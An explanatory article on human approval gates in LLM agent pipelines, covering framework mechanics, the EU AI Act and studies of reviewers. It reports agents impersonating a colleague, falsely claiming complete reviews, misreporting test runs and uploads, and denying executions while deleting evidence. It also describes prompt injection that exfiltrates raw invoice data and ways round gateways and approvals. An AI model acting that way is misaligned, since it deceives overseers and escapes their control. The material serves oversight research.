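# Human reviewers inside LLM agent pipelines: how they intercept unsafe and biased outputs

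## The human reviewer's place in an agent pipeline

A language-model agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps and acts through software tools. It can run commands, send messages, edit files or change database records, and each request to act is a tool call. Many organisations that use agents build in approval gates, where the software halts until a person, the reviewer, has approved, changed or rejected what the agent is about to do or publish. People often call this arrangement a "human in the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) treats it as one form of human oversight, which it defines as any mechanism that lets people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system.

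### How an error travels

An agent runs in a loop. The model reads the task and the record so far, plans the next step, issues a tool call, reads the result, and repeats until it delivers an answer or something stops it. The loop itself does not check whether intermediate results are true, so anything the model writes at step 3, including an error, becomes part of what it reads at step 4.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe a failed run in which an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code, copy the code and start a server. The agent had administrator rights in the company chat. Instead of looking Alex Turner up in the directory, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent its question to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting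 for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still renamed. Only two of the agent's 98 actions, the renaming and the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent. A reviewer could have questioned either of them, but would have had nothing to reject during the 81 turns of waiting.

Errors also pass from one agent to another. In ten of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, a manager agent gave its team a garbled version of the task or a different one, and the team worked on the wrong question. Errors can also pass between the parts of a single system. *SHIELDA* (2025), a paper on exception handling in agent workflows, cites a case in which an image detector labelled a tomato as an apple and the planning component relied on that label, without any failure signal.

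Wang and colleagues found that, in the 88 runs from the larger of their two collections, the error entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run. The median gap between the error and its visible symptom was two thirds of the run. In 68 of the 95 runs across both collections, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, but agents acted on that evidence in seven of them.

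That is an argument for having another reader, human or automated, check the log. By the study's estimate, an independent judge (a separate checker that reads the evidence the agent ignored) would have caught the fault in 70 runs and human review in 31. These numbers are uncertain because a language model did the annotation and nobody has yet compared it with human annotators. They are also judgements based on logs, since the researchers did not re-run any agent with the control in place. The runs involved no people and changed no shared or outside system, so they provide little evidence about real-world harm.

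### Why the moment before the act matters

Discarding the agent's notes may be enough to fix an error that has stayed inside them, but this would have rescued only 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the other runs, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, and a restart would have repeated it.

Once a tool call has changed something elsewhere, the remedy depends on what it changed. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever repairs the damage must already be able to restore that state without another person's help. No outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An overwritten file in a private folder with a version history meets all three conditions. A customer list that an agent has emailed to the wrong address fails the third, and a backup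 doesn't help because the recipient has read the list.

Restorable changes also get harder to reverse as other people keep working. In Waghmare and Sufi's file experiments, restoring a saved copy recovered the original contents but erased the edits a colleague had made in the meantime. In a database, deleting a table the agent had created could destroy a row someone had since added, while leaving the database looking exactly as it did before the agent acted.

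Writers disagree about how reversible some actions are. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions into four classes: those that change nothing, those with an exact inverse, those that can be acceptably compensated for, and those with no practical remedy, such as a settled payment or the deletion of unique data without a backup. It counts a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in their least reversible class, even if the sender can delete the message afterwards. Each view seems right for some emails. A correction is enough to fix a wrong meeting time but can't undo the leak of a medical record, so an approval rule based only on the type of tool call will handle at least one of these cases badly.

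It is uncertain how many tools can take actions that are hard to reverse. Waghmare and Sufi's draft registry covers 536 tools and puts 115 of them, about a fifth, in the least reversible class and 333 in the most harmless. But when one of the two authors reviewed a selection of the labels with AI assistance, he agreed with only 75 of the 148 he rated, and most of his changes moved tools to a less reversible class.

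*Parallax* (2026) presents a design for securing agents. Its software saves a copy of a resource before any destructive change within its own domain. It cannot guarantee that emails, published messages and calls to other companies' services can be undone, so the paper recommends human approval before irreversible actions of that kind.

### What a reviewer may have to stop

The plainest case is an unsafe action. Mitchell and colleagues list agents that silently delete files, send out sensitive information, exploit software vulnerabilities or make unauthorised financial transactions. Because the harm lies in the act, a reviewer who understands the tool call and its target can often recognise it from that one request.

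Bias can be hard to see in a single output. Suppose an agent ranks job applicants and places women lower than equally qualified men. Each ranking may look defensible on its own. The unfairness shows when someone compares many rankings, but an approval gate usually presents one at a time. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) lists bias and misclassification (such as flagging a legitimate payment as fraud) among the risks that lead organisations to involve people in recruitment, credit and benefits decisions. It adds that merely including a person is unlikely to prevent wrongful outcomes.

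Agents can also produce content that is inappropriate or wrong, such as an insulting reply to a customer or a report with an invented source. To catch it, the reviewer needs knowledge of the subject more than knowledge of the software. A long text or a piece of code often has no single correct version to compare it with, and a sentence with a false figure can read as fluently as a true one. The distinction between these cases matters when interpreting the evidence, because a reviewer who reliably stops dangerous commands may still be poor at noticing discrimination.

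### Before, during and after

At an approval gate, an agent's action waits for a person's approval and doesn't happen if nobody answers. Under live monitoring, the agent keeps working while a person watches and can interrupt it. This takes less time, but the person has to notice the problem and react before the harmful call goes through, and as Mitchell and colleagues point out, agents produce intermediate steps faster than people can meaningfully review them. In post-hoc review, a person inspects the agent's actions after they have taken effect. This cannot prevent the first harm, but it can stop a second harm of the same kind. It can also find patterns across many cases, which makes it better suited to catching bias than its lateness suggests.

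The European Union's TechDispatch groups approval and live monitoring together as real-time oversight and describes this as the most consequential stage, because a person can still step in before an output takes effect. It reserves the term "before" for checks made before the system is deployed. Readers of policy documents can easily confuse this with approval before a single act.

It also matters who the reviewer is. With a coding assistant on a laptop, the reviewer is usually the user. Users know better than anyone what they wanted, but they have to judge the safety of each step while also wanting the task finished. After enough requests, nearly all of them harmless, many stop paying close attention, which is usually called approval fatigue. A dedicated reviewer, such as a bank employee who checks payments that an agent has prepared, is closer to the operator described in the TechDispatch,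 who has proper training and enough authority to override the system. This reviewer has no stake in finishing the user's task, but may also have little idea what the user meant by it.

### Older versions of the problem

Mitchell and colleagues trace the human in the loop to three traditions. In aviation, the human must prevent unintended harm. In the debate over autonomous weapons, the human must authorise consequential actions. In machine learning, the human supplies labels and corrections from which a model learns. Someone who clicks "approve" in an agent's window may be filling all three roles, perhaps without knowing that the click can become training data.

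*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of what goes wrong when people oversee automated systems. It is about process plants, with examples from flight decks. Bainbridge observed that designers automate because they consider the human operator unreliable, then leave that operator whatever they could not work out how to automate. The operator ends up with an arbitrary collection of tasks, usually including watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

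Her first objection to this arrangement comes from vigilance experiments, which had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm therefore has to monitor the process, and somebody must notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a written log does not force them to pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An operator who must take over suddenly also lacks a current picture of the process. Manual operators used to come in a quarter to half an hour early to build one up. Skills also fade without use, a worry that Mitchell and colleagues now extend to the overseers of agents.

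Bainbridge argued that if a company installed a computer because it decides better and faster than the operator, checking its decisions is an impossible task for that operator. The operator cannot verify the decisions in real time and can at most judge whether they look acceptable. If human judgement was inadequate in the first place, it is unclear how reliable that assessment is.

These problems carry over only partly to approval gates. The vigilance problem partly goes away because the pipeline halts and calls the reviewer, who does not have to watch a quiet screen. The reviewer still lacks a full picture of the task, having arrived in the middle of work that someone or something else has been doing. The impossible task carries over only in part, because Bainbridge had in mind decisions that engineers could specify fully, and an agent's instructions are rarely that complete. A user may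 write far worse code than the agent and still know that the folder it proposes to delete holds the only copy of the family photographs. The objection is strongest where the reviewer knows nothing that the agent does not. For cases where a person must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, Bainbridge recommended making the computer decide by methods and at a speed that the person can follow, even if that is less efficient.

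### What European law asks of an overseer

The EU's AI Act turns oversight into a legal duty for "high-risk" systems. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to the job must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor it for anomalies;
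- stay aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

Most of this concerns what a person is able to do. The article does not require human approval before every action. It comes close for remote biometric identification, where a deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it (with exceptions for some law-enforcement, migration, border-control and asylum uses). The power to "reverse" an output is useful only to the extent that the output can be reversed.

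These duties do not apply yet. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, they start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation. Its preamble attributes this timing to the late preparation of technical standards and national supervisory structures. Systems already on the market by those dates come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

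### Counting what a reviewer stops

We can tell whether a reviewer does the job by counting. In a hypothetical example, an agent proposes 1,000 tool calls, 20 of which are harmful.

| | Reviewer stops it | Reviewer lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful calls | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Harmless calls | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 64 | 936 | 1,000 |

The catch rate is the share of harmful items that the reviewer stops, here 15 of 20, or 75%. The miss rate is the remainder, 25%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that the reviewer stops or flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Although this rate is low, false alarms make up 49 of the 64 stops because harmless items are far more common than harmful ones.

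Overall accuracy is a poor measure for the same reason. This reviewer decides correctly in 946 of 1,000 cases, while someone who approved everything without reading it would be right in 980 and have a catch rate of zero.

The reviewer may have let the five harmful calls through for lack of evidence, or may have had the evidence and accepted the agent's proposal anyway, which is automation bias. The table does not show which. An experimenter can test this by showing comparable reviewers the same calls with and without the agent's recommendation, leaving the other evidence unchanged. If they stop 18 of the 20 calls without the recommendation and 15 with it, the recommendation accounts for three of the five misses, and the other two need another explanation.

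## How a pipeline stops an action and waits for a decision

A catch rate is meaningful only if a rejected call does not run and an approved call runs as the reviewer saw it. The software around the model has to ensure both. Suppose a customer tells an online shop that a kettle arrived broken, and the shop's support agent decides to refund €80 and email the customer about it.

### From proposal to result

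The model inside the agent can only request an action. Its tool call names a tool and supplies the arguments, roughly "issue a refund, order 4417, €80", and separate code carries out the request. The approval gate sits in that code. LangChain's documentation page *Human-in-the-loop* describes a ready-made gate for agents built on LangGraph, the company's software framework. The gate checks each tool call against the developer's list of tools that need review. If the list includes refunds but not order lookups, the lookup runs straight away, while the refund request halts the run before the payment code starts.

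The rule can also depend on the arguments. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* documents the company's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents. In an example meant to show the syntax, a support agent always needs approval to cancel an order, but needs it to send an email only if the subject line contains the word "refund". Such rules are applied literally, so an email about a refund would go out unreviewed if its subject line didn't contain that word.

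After the run halts, the software saves its state, including the conversation so far and the pending calls. LangGraph stores this state under a thread ID, and LangChain notes that resuming under a different ID starts an empty thread. With OpenAI's toolkit, the application can store the paused run as text in a database and load it later in another process. The text includes the application's own data, so OpenAI advises developers to keep secrets out of it. Because the state is saved, no program has to keep running while the reviewer decides. *Non-blocking human-in-the-loop agents* (Caldeira, 2026) describes a July 2026 revision of MCP, a standard for connecting agents to tools, that lets an agent pause for approval without holding a server connection open.

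Next, the request for approval should go to an employee, since the customer has an interest in approving the refund. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing division, AWS, describes one way to send it. The workflow issues a token that identifies this pause, then stops. A separate approval application receives the token, notifies the reviewer, presents the case and sends the token back with the decision.

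LangChain's gate accepts four kinds of answer. The reviewer can approve the call, edit its arguments (for example, reducing a refund from €80 to €40 because only part of the order was faulty), reject it with feedback, or respond. "Respond" is for tools that ask a person a question, and the reviewer's text becomes the tool's result. LangChain warns against using it to refuse an action, because the model receives the text as a successful result. An employee who "responds" to the refund request with "not this time" has stopped the payment, but the agent may still tell the customer that the money is on its way. A reviewer who needs more information can reject the call and put the question in the feedback.

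After the decision, the software reloads the saved state. It either runs the call or gives the refusal to the model, and the agent carries on until it finishes or reaches another gate.

### How the frameworks differ

Amazon Bedrock Agents, AWS's service for building agents, can pause an action in two ways. The first, described in *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function*, shows the proposed action to the user, who can confirm or deny it. The second, described in *Return control to the agent developer by sending elicited information*, sends the tool's name and arguments, with an identifier, to the developer's application, which runs the call itself. The application then returns the result with the same identifier so that the agent can continue.

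| | Possible answers | What runs the approved call | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph with LangChain's gate | approve, edit, reject, respond | the framework | the run waits indefinitely |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | approve or reject, for one call or for that tool for the rest of the run | the framework | the application keeps the saved run until it resumes it |
| Bedrock user confirmation | confirm or deny | the agent service | the application must handle it |
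| Bedrock return of control | whatever the application offers, including edits | the application | the application must handle it |

AWS considers both Bedrock versions better suited to cases where the application's user is also the approver. It suggests the token method when the reviewer is a separate person, such as the shop's employee.

Editing is useful, but it can bypass checks the agent has already made. AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* gives the example of an employee who asks an HR assistant for three days off. The agent checks the request against a balance of five days and returns control. If the employee then changes three days to 100 in the form, the agent does not check again, so the leave system has to reject the request. In the shop, the payment system would need its own limit to stop a reviewer who types €800 instead of €80.

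LangChain recommends keeping edits small, since a large change may lead the model to rethink its approach and run the tool more than once. By default, LangChain's software adds a note to the result saying that a human reviewer replaced the call. AG-UI's *Interrupts*, part of an open protocol for connecting agents to user interfaces, recommends treating edited arguments as a complete replacement for the originals, so a form that sent back only the new amount would lose the order number.

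### Enforcement outside the prompt

A developer could write "always ask a person before issuing a refund" into the agent's instructions. Models often respect such restrictions. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) adapted three retail-support tasks (an address change, a return and a cancellation) so that permission for the change could be withdrawn. Every model that received a visible notice did not make the change.

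Other text the model reads can override the instruction. AWS recommends confirmation partly as a defence against prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material the agent will process. The customer's complaint might contain the line "a manager has already approved this refund", and the model may act on it. Code that checks for a stored approval before calling the payment system never reads the complaint, so the line has no effect on it.

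AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* puts the rule in a gateway that the agent's calls have to pass through. The rule covers only calls that go through the gateway. If the support agent can also run arbitrary commands on a machine that holds the payment system's password, it can issue a refund without using the refund tool.

### Tying an approval to one action

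Another risk is that the software runs a different action from the one the reviewer approved, such as paying €800 instead of €80. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) compared how agent frameworks handle this. When LangGraph and Agno resumed, they ran whatever arguments the saved thread then held, so anyone who could alter the thread could substitute a different action. Pydantic AI took the arguments from a message history supplied by the caller. In CrewAI, one piece of code could change arguments that an earlier piece had approved. AutoGen did better, running exactly the code the reviewer had approved, and MCP keeps the arguments on the server. These results concern each framework's documented approval feature, and developers can build stricter controls on top.

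One remedy is to store the approval with a fingerprint of the call's arguments, a short code that changes if any argument changes. The pipeline then compares the fingerprint again just before the call runs. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* found that OpenAI's toolkit looks up each decision by the call's ID and such a fingerprint. *Agenra* (2026), a proposed language for controlling what agents may do, issues a permit for one operation with specific arguments. If the amount changes after approval, the permit no longer matches and the call cannot run without a new one.

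In its default mode, LangChain's gate can also mix up decisions because it matches the reviewer's answers to requests by their order in a list. Suppose the refund and the email are both waiting, and the reviewer rejects the refund but approves the email. If the application sends the two answers in the wrong order, the pipeline will issue the refund and block the email. A newer mode matches each answer to its request by ID. LangChain recommends this mode for new agents and plans to make it the default.

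Matching the arguments isn't always enough, because an action can depend on things outside them. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* collected cases of failed approval in agent products. In twelve, the product did something beyond what was named, displayed or recorded in the approval. In another five, the approval still applied after a change to a script, a configuration entry or something else the action relied on. For example, if someone rewrites a refund script after a reviewer approves running it, the new version could run under the old approval.

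### While the request waits

Even an unaltered request can become wrong while it waits. The customer might phone the shop and get the money back from another employee. The arguments would still match, but the payment would now be a mistake. LangChain therefore advises developers to reread outside information, such as prices, stock and policies, after a long pause and before the action runs. For the kettle refund, that means checking whether order 4417 has already been refunded.

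How often this matters probably depends more on the setting than on the length of the wait. *Approved Too Late* (2026) replayed automated approval decisions against later conditions in five simulated environments. With the same shift in time, between 5.3% and 48.4% of verdicts changed, depending on the environment. The study involved no people and simulated systems that adjust their own operation, so these percentages are weak evidence about refunds. But the ninefold spread is a reason to be wary of using one expiry time for every kind of action.

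Frameworks differ widely in how long they will wait for a decision. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop* describes a workflow approval that can stay open for months or longer. AG-UI lets the agent attach an expiry time to each request, after which a late answer produces an error. Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent* describes an approval workflow that cancels the action if the time limit passes, with a timer that keeps counting through disruptions. If approvals may wait for some time, OpenAI recommends storing a version number with the saved run, since the agent or its tools might change in the meantime.

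AWS considers an approval workflow without a time limit bad practice because the agent can stall indefinitely. It suggests that when time runs out, the pipeline should notify a second reviewer, escalate to management or fall back to a safe default, usually blocking the action. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* similarly advises against going ahead with an action in cybersecurity work if the review times out or becomes unavailable. Blocking the refund would delay it for the customer, but blocking is a worse default when doing nothing causes the harm. For example, an agent that has asked to freeze a stolen bank card should not give up just because nobody answered.

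A pending approval does not have to hold up other work. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) proposes that the agent receive a pending notice with an estimated waiting time and continue with other tasks until the decision arrives. OpenAI's toolkit lets an application settle some requests and leave others pending, whereas AG-UI requires an answer to every open request before the run can resume. Settling requests separately creates a problem for the shop if the agent proposes the refund and the email together. The reviewer could approve the email first, and the customer would read that the money had been sent when the refund was still pending or had been rejected. It is safer for the agent to write the email only after it receives the result of the refund.

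### Paying once

Resuming a paused run can repeat work. LangGraph divides an agent's program into steps called nodes, and after a pause it restarts the whole node instead of continuing from the line where it stopped. If the node first emails the customer "we are looking into your refund" and then asks for approval, the customer gets that email twice. LangChain tells developers to put such actions after the pause or in a separate node, or to make them idempotent, meaning that doing them twice has the same effect as doing them once. Setting an order's status to "under review" is idempotent, but sending €80 is idempotent only if the payment system detects that the second request is a duplicate.

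The newer mode of LangChain's gate, which matches answers by ID, can lead to the same action running twice. If an application sends several answers at once and one is invalid, the tools for the valid answers can run while their requests still appear as pending. An employee who sees the refund still pending and approves it again pays the customer twice. LangChain advises checking the answers before sending them together, or sending them one at a time.

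An approval can also work twice if someone restores an older copy of the saved run. *Approve What, Exactly?* found this in five of its entries. The software recorded the approval's use only within the run, so rolling back the run erased that record, and the approval had no expiry date or one-time number that would have exposed the repeat. *Agenra* marks each permit as used before the tool starts, and the permit stays used even if the tool fails, so a refund that fails because the bank's server was down needs a new approval.

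### How a rejection gets back to the agent

When a reviewer rejects a call, the model has to receive notice of the rejection, or it will continue as if the tool had run. In the JavaScript version of OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, the application can attach a rejection message, which the model receives for that specific call. Without one, the model receives a standard refusal text. LangChain's gate likewise creates a result for the rejected call and passes it to the model. In *Agent-First Tool API*, the denial includes the approver's reasons, which the agent can show to the user.

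The reviewer's reasons for refusing an action affect what the agent does next. If the reviewer writes "we already sent a replacement kettle on Tuesday", the agent can drop the refund and email the customer about the delivery. If the agent receives only a refusal, it may well try again with a smaller amount or a gift voucher, and each attempt can bring the reviewer another request. OpenAI's toolkit lets the reviewer reject every further use of a tool for the rest of the run, which ends the repetition but also blocks a justified refund for another item. The agent may also repeat the reviewer's reasons, so a comment like "Customer has a history of false claims" could appear in the reply to the customer.

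Amazon's user confirmation returns only the user's choice to confirm or deny. With return of control, the application writes the result it sends back to the agent, so a developer can include an explanation.

In one situation, LangChain's gate runs a tool call even though the reviewer rejected it. A developer can attach a condition to a tool, for instance that only refunds above €50 need review, and the software checks the condition again when the run resumes. If the condition no longer requires review, the call runs regardless of the reviewer's decision. Suppose the condition reads its limit from the shop's settings, and a manager raises that limit to €100 while an €80 refund is waiting. The customer then gets the refund even if the reviewer rejects it. LangChain's documentation says the condition must always give the same result for the same call.

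### Recording who decided what

AWS recommends logging the reviewer's identity, the times of the notification and the response, the action, the decision and any escalation. Under its token method, the approval application submits the reviewer's response, so AWS advises adding the application's logs to the workflow's record to capture who decided and why. AG-UI's audit trail links the agent's original proposal, the user's decision with any edits, and the result. In the kettle example, the trail could show that the agent proposed €80, an employee reduced it to €40 and the payment system paid €40. If the log held only the final payment, an investigator could not tell whether the agent or the employee had chosen the amount.

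### Where to put the gate

The gate usually stands in front of a tool call, as it has so far in this section. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveyed 15 systems that pause for approval and found that most ask about single commands or calls. The reviewer sees a specific action and its arguments, and the software can block exactly that action. Still, when an agent operates a computer by mouse and keyboard, OpenAI's toolkit can bundle several actions, such as moving the pointer and clicking, into one approval request.

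A gate on the final output comes after the agent has acted. The reviewer can catch an insult or a wrong delivery date before the customer reads the answer, but the refund has already gone through. The answer may also misreport what happened. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures in delegated tasks, recommends giving users evidence from the system itself, such as screenshots or short replays, so that they need not rely on the agent's account. To find out whether the customer got €80, a reviewer should check the payment record.

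In larger pipelines, agents pass work to each other, and a person can review it at the handoff. The shop might have one agent that sorts complaints and another that handles billing. With OpenAI's toolkit, a developer can require approval before the first agent calls the second as a tool, and again before the second issues a refund. Both requests reach the reviewer through the same outer run. At the handoff, the reviewer could notice a garbled task description, like those in some of Wang and colleagues' failed runs, before the second agent starts work. But the refund amount may not have been decided yet, so the later approval is still needed.

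Handoffs also leave gaps in automated checks. In OpenAI's toolkit, input checks run only for the first agent in a chain, and output checks run only for the agent that produces the final answer. If a third agent writes the reply to the customer, neither covers the billing agent in the middle. OpenAI advises putting the check next to the tool that causes the effect.

A pipeline can stop for a decision as early as the planning stage. Before doing anything, the support agent could propose to look up the order, confirm the damage, refund the kettle and email the customer. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers and found that they planned jointly with their agents and set limits in advance, as well as watching the work and reviewing it afterwards. Reading one plan takes less effort than judging a long series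 of calls, and a reviewer can see from the plan if the agent has misunderstood the complaint.

However, a good plan can still go wrong when the agent carries it out. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) argues that turning a goal into a plan and turning the plan into action each create their own conditions for failure. For example, an agent whose plan says "refund the kettle" can end up refunding the whole order. Approving a plan restricts the agent only if code compares its later calls with what the reviewer agreed to. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists a preview of the plan among the practical means of oversight, along with a separate confirmation for steps that are irreversible, ambiguous or outside the ordinary scope.

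In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 participants work with agents on live websites and compared four oversight strategies, which differed in how the work was delegated and how closely the user was engaged. Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but those strategies did not improve participants' success at intervening as much once such an action became visible. Across the study, the choice of strategy more reliably affected how often people were exposed to problematic actions than whether they could correct them.

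This fits the difference between the two kinds of gate, because agreeing on a plan can prevent a misunderstanding but does little to alert the user when something goes wrong later. Chen and colleagues' qualitative findings suggest that people's decisions to intervene depended partly on whether they could recognise that a risky moment called for their judgement. No strategy scored best on all of the participants' subjective ratings. Forty-eight participants are too few to rank four strategies finely with confidence, and they were ordinary users of an agent, not dedicated reviewers. Still, the results give the shop a reason to keep the gate on the refund even if an employee has already approved the plan.

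## What the reviewer is shown

A reviewer who sees the arguments of a refund request can notice that someone has typed €800 instead of €80. Some harmful requests offer no such clue. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor "summary totals only". Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The user permits the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable, but approving the request would send the auditor the raw invoice rows that the user had excluded.

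### Harm that builds up over several steps

Hossain and colleagues call a violation local if the call and its arguments are enough to reveal it, as with a transfer to a prohibited recipient. They call it cumulative if a reviewer can recognise it only by connecting the call with earlier steps. In the invoice case, the agent had to read the invoices and write a file, and the auditor was expecting one. A reviewer asked about each step separately could reasonably approve all three and still let the raw rows out. Even without an attacker, an agent that misunderstood the restriction could build the same file.

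The usual checks would not help much here. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 33.6% said they skim them. Some look mainly at the named file (31.8%) or at the command or title (25.2%). Nearly all were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, and 67.3% were less willing to grant a request that did not fit the task. These habits are sensible, but the invoice agent needed only read access to get the raw rows, and its final request fitted the task. The figures are also self-reported, so they may overstate how careful people are.

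### The agent's own account

Asking the agent what is in report.csv would give the reviewer only a weak check, because the same model that followed the vendor's instructions would write the answer. Agents' accounts of their work are often unreliable even when nobody has interfered with the agent.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models file-review jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service, and compared each final report with the log of what the agent had read. They counted a file as touched if at least one line unique to it had reached the model. Even by that lenient standard, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, the agent falsely claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5%, its final report did not disclose the gap.

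Runs with a false claim of completeness missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% for runs that touched every file. Runs with an admitted gap missed even more, 76.8%, but users could learn from those reports that something remained unread. The researchers made the jobs demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims, so these rates probably don't apply to routine work.

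In everyday use, omission may matter more than false claims. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) studied recorded sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. In the 5,115 sessions with both a final report and a log, the report mentioned an average of 9.4% of the agent's actions. Some omission is expected in a summary, and a typical session had 59 actions and only four claims in the report. But the further an agent had departed from its stated plan, the more the sequence of actions in its report resembled the plan instead of the log. A reviewer who had approved the plan could read a report that seemed to confirm it when the agent had done something else.

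Some of the claims were unsupported. One report said that all tests had passed, but the agent had only searched the test files and never run them. Another said that the agent had uploaded its changes to the shared repository, but the log showed no upload.

A second model can't always be relied on to check the claims. When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a language model compare 99 claims with the logs, it judged 66 supported, while a human coder found support for 36. The two agreed little better than chance would predict, and in most of their disagreements, the model gave the agent credit that the human did not.

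*Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) placed harmful code where agents might run it. Agents mentioned the security problem in thirteen final reports. In three of those, they denied that the code had run, although independent logs recorded 2, 6 and 19 executions. Some agents also deleted or overwrote the file that the code had left as a marker, so a reviewer who ignored the report and inspected the finished folder could have been misled as well.

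None of these studies depends on an agent intending to deceive. In practice, a reviewer needs a record that the model did not write. Of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed, 62.6% had doubted actions that agents claimed to be taking, and two thirds said they check the agent's reasoning trace, logs or trajectory. The reasoning trace is weaker evidence than the recorded calls, because the model writes the trace itself, while the surrounding software records the calls.

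### From a log to a consequence

A complete log of the invoice task contains everything the reviewer needs, but it may run to a dozen steps, of which only two or three matter. Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, that assembles the relevant steps for the reviewer. Its software records the calls the agent issues, with their arguments and effects, and never uses the agent's description of them.

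The central technique is lineage tracking, which means keeping a list of the sources each file descends from. If the agent writes a new file from several inputs, the new file inherits all their sources:

L(new file) ⊇ L(input 1) ∪ L(input 2) ∪ … ∪ L(input k)

L is a file's set of sources. The rule is deliberately cautious and keeps a source on the list even if none of its content ended up in the new file. In the invoice case, a file's sources alone can't show whether there was a violation, because legitimate totals also come from raw rows. The software therefore distinguishes between deriving a file, copying it and granting access to it, and compares the file's history with the user's restriction. Its verdict is "allowed", "violation", or "unknown" if the record is incomplete.

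Four principles determine what appears on the screen:

- Restate the user's intent. The screen quotes "summary totals only" word for word, so the reviewer need not rely on memory.
- Show the exact action. The tool, file and recipient come from the software's record, and the approval covers only those arguments.
- State the combined consequence. A short statement above the buttons explains that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that the proposed send would transfer that file to the auditor.
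- Keep every claim checkable. The reviewer can open the logged events behind the statement, and any gap in the evidence appears as a gap.

The screen does not show the software's verdict. It describes what would happen, and the reviewer has to decide whether the user allowed it.

### Four displays compared

To test the design, Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four displays. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests, six harmless and six harmful, for a total of 960 decisions. The requests involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and procurement, and some came at the end of 12-step tasks.

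| What the volunteers saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| The same, plus exact arguments | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, user's restriction and full log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
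| The same facts, with a linked statement of consequences | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Harmful approvals fell by 27 when reviewers saw the full log instead of the plain prompt, and by another ten when they saw the linked statement. The linked statement added no facts, so only this last comparison tests whether organising the evidence helps.

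It is uncertain whether the linked statement helps reviewers more than the log does. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, and the same scenarios recurred across volunteers. After adjusting for this repetition, the researchers estimated that the linked statement reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. The 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so it includes no effect, as does the interval for comprehension. The interval for the time saved, about five seconds per decision, only just excludes zero. The researchers did not preregister the study (publicly fix their analysis in advance), and they describe the results as exploratory.

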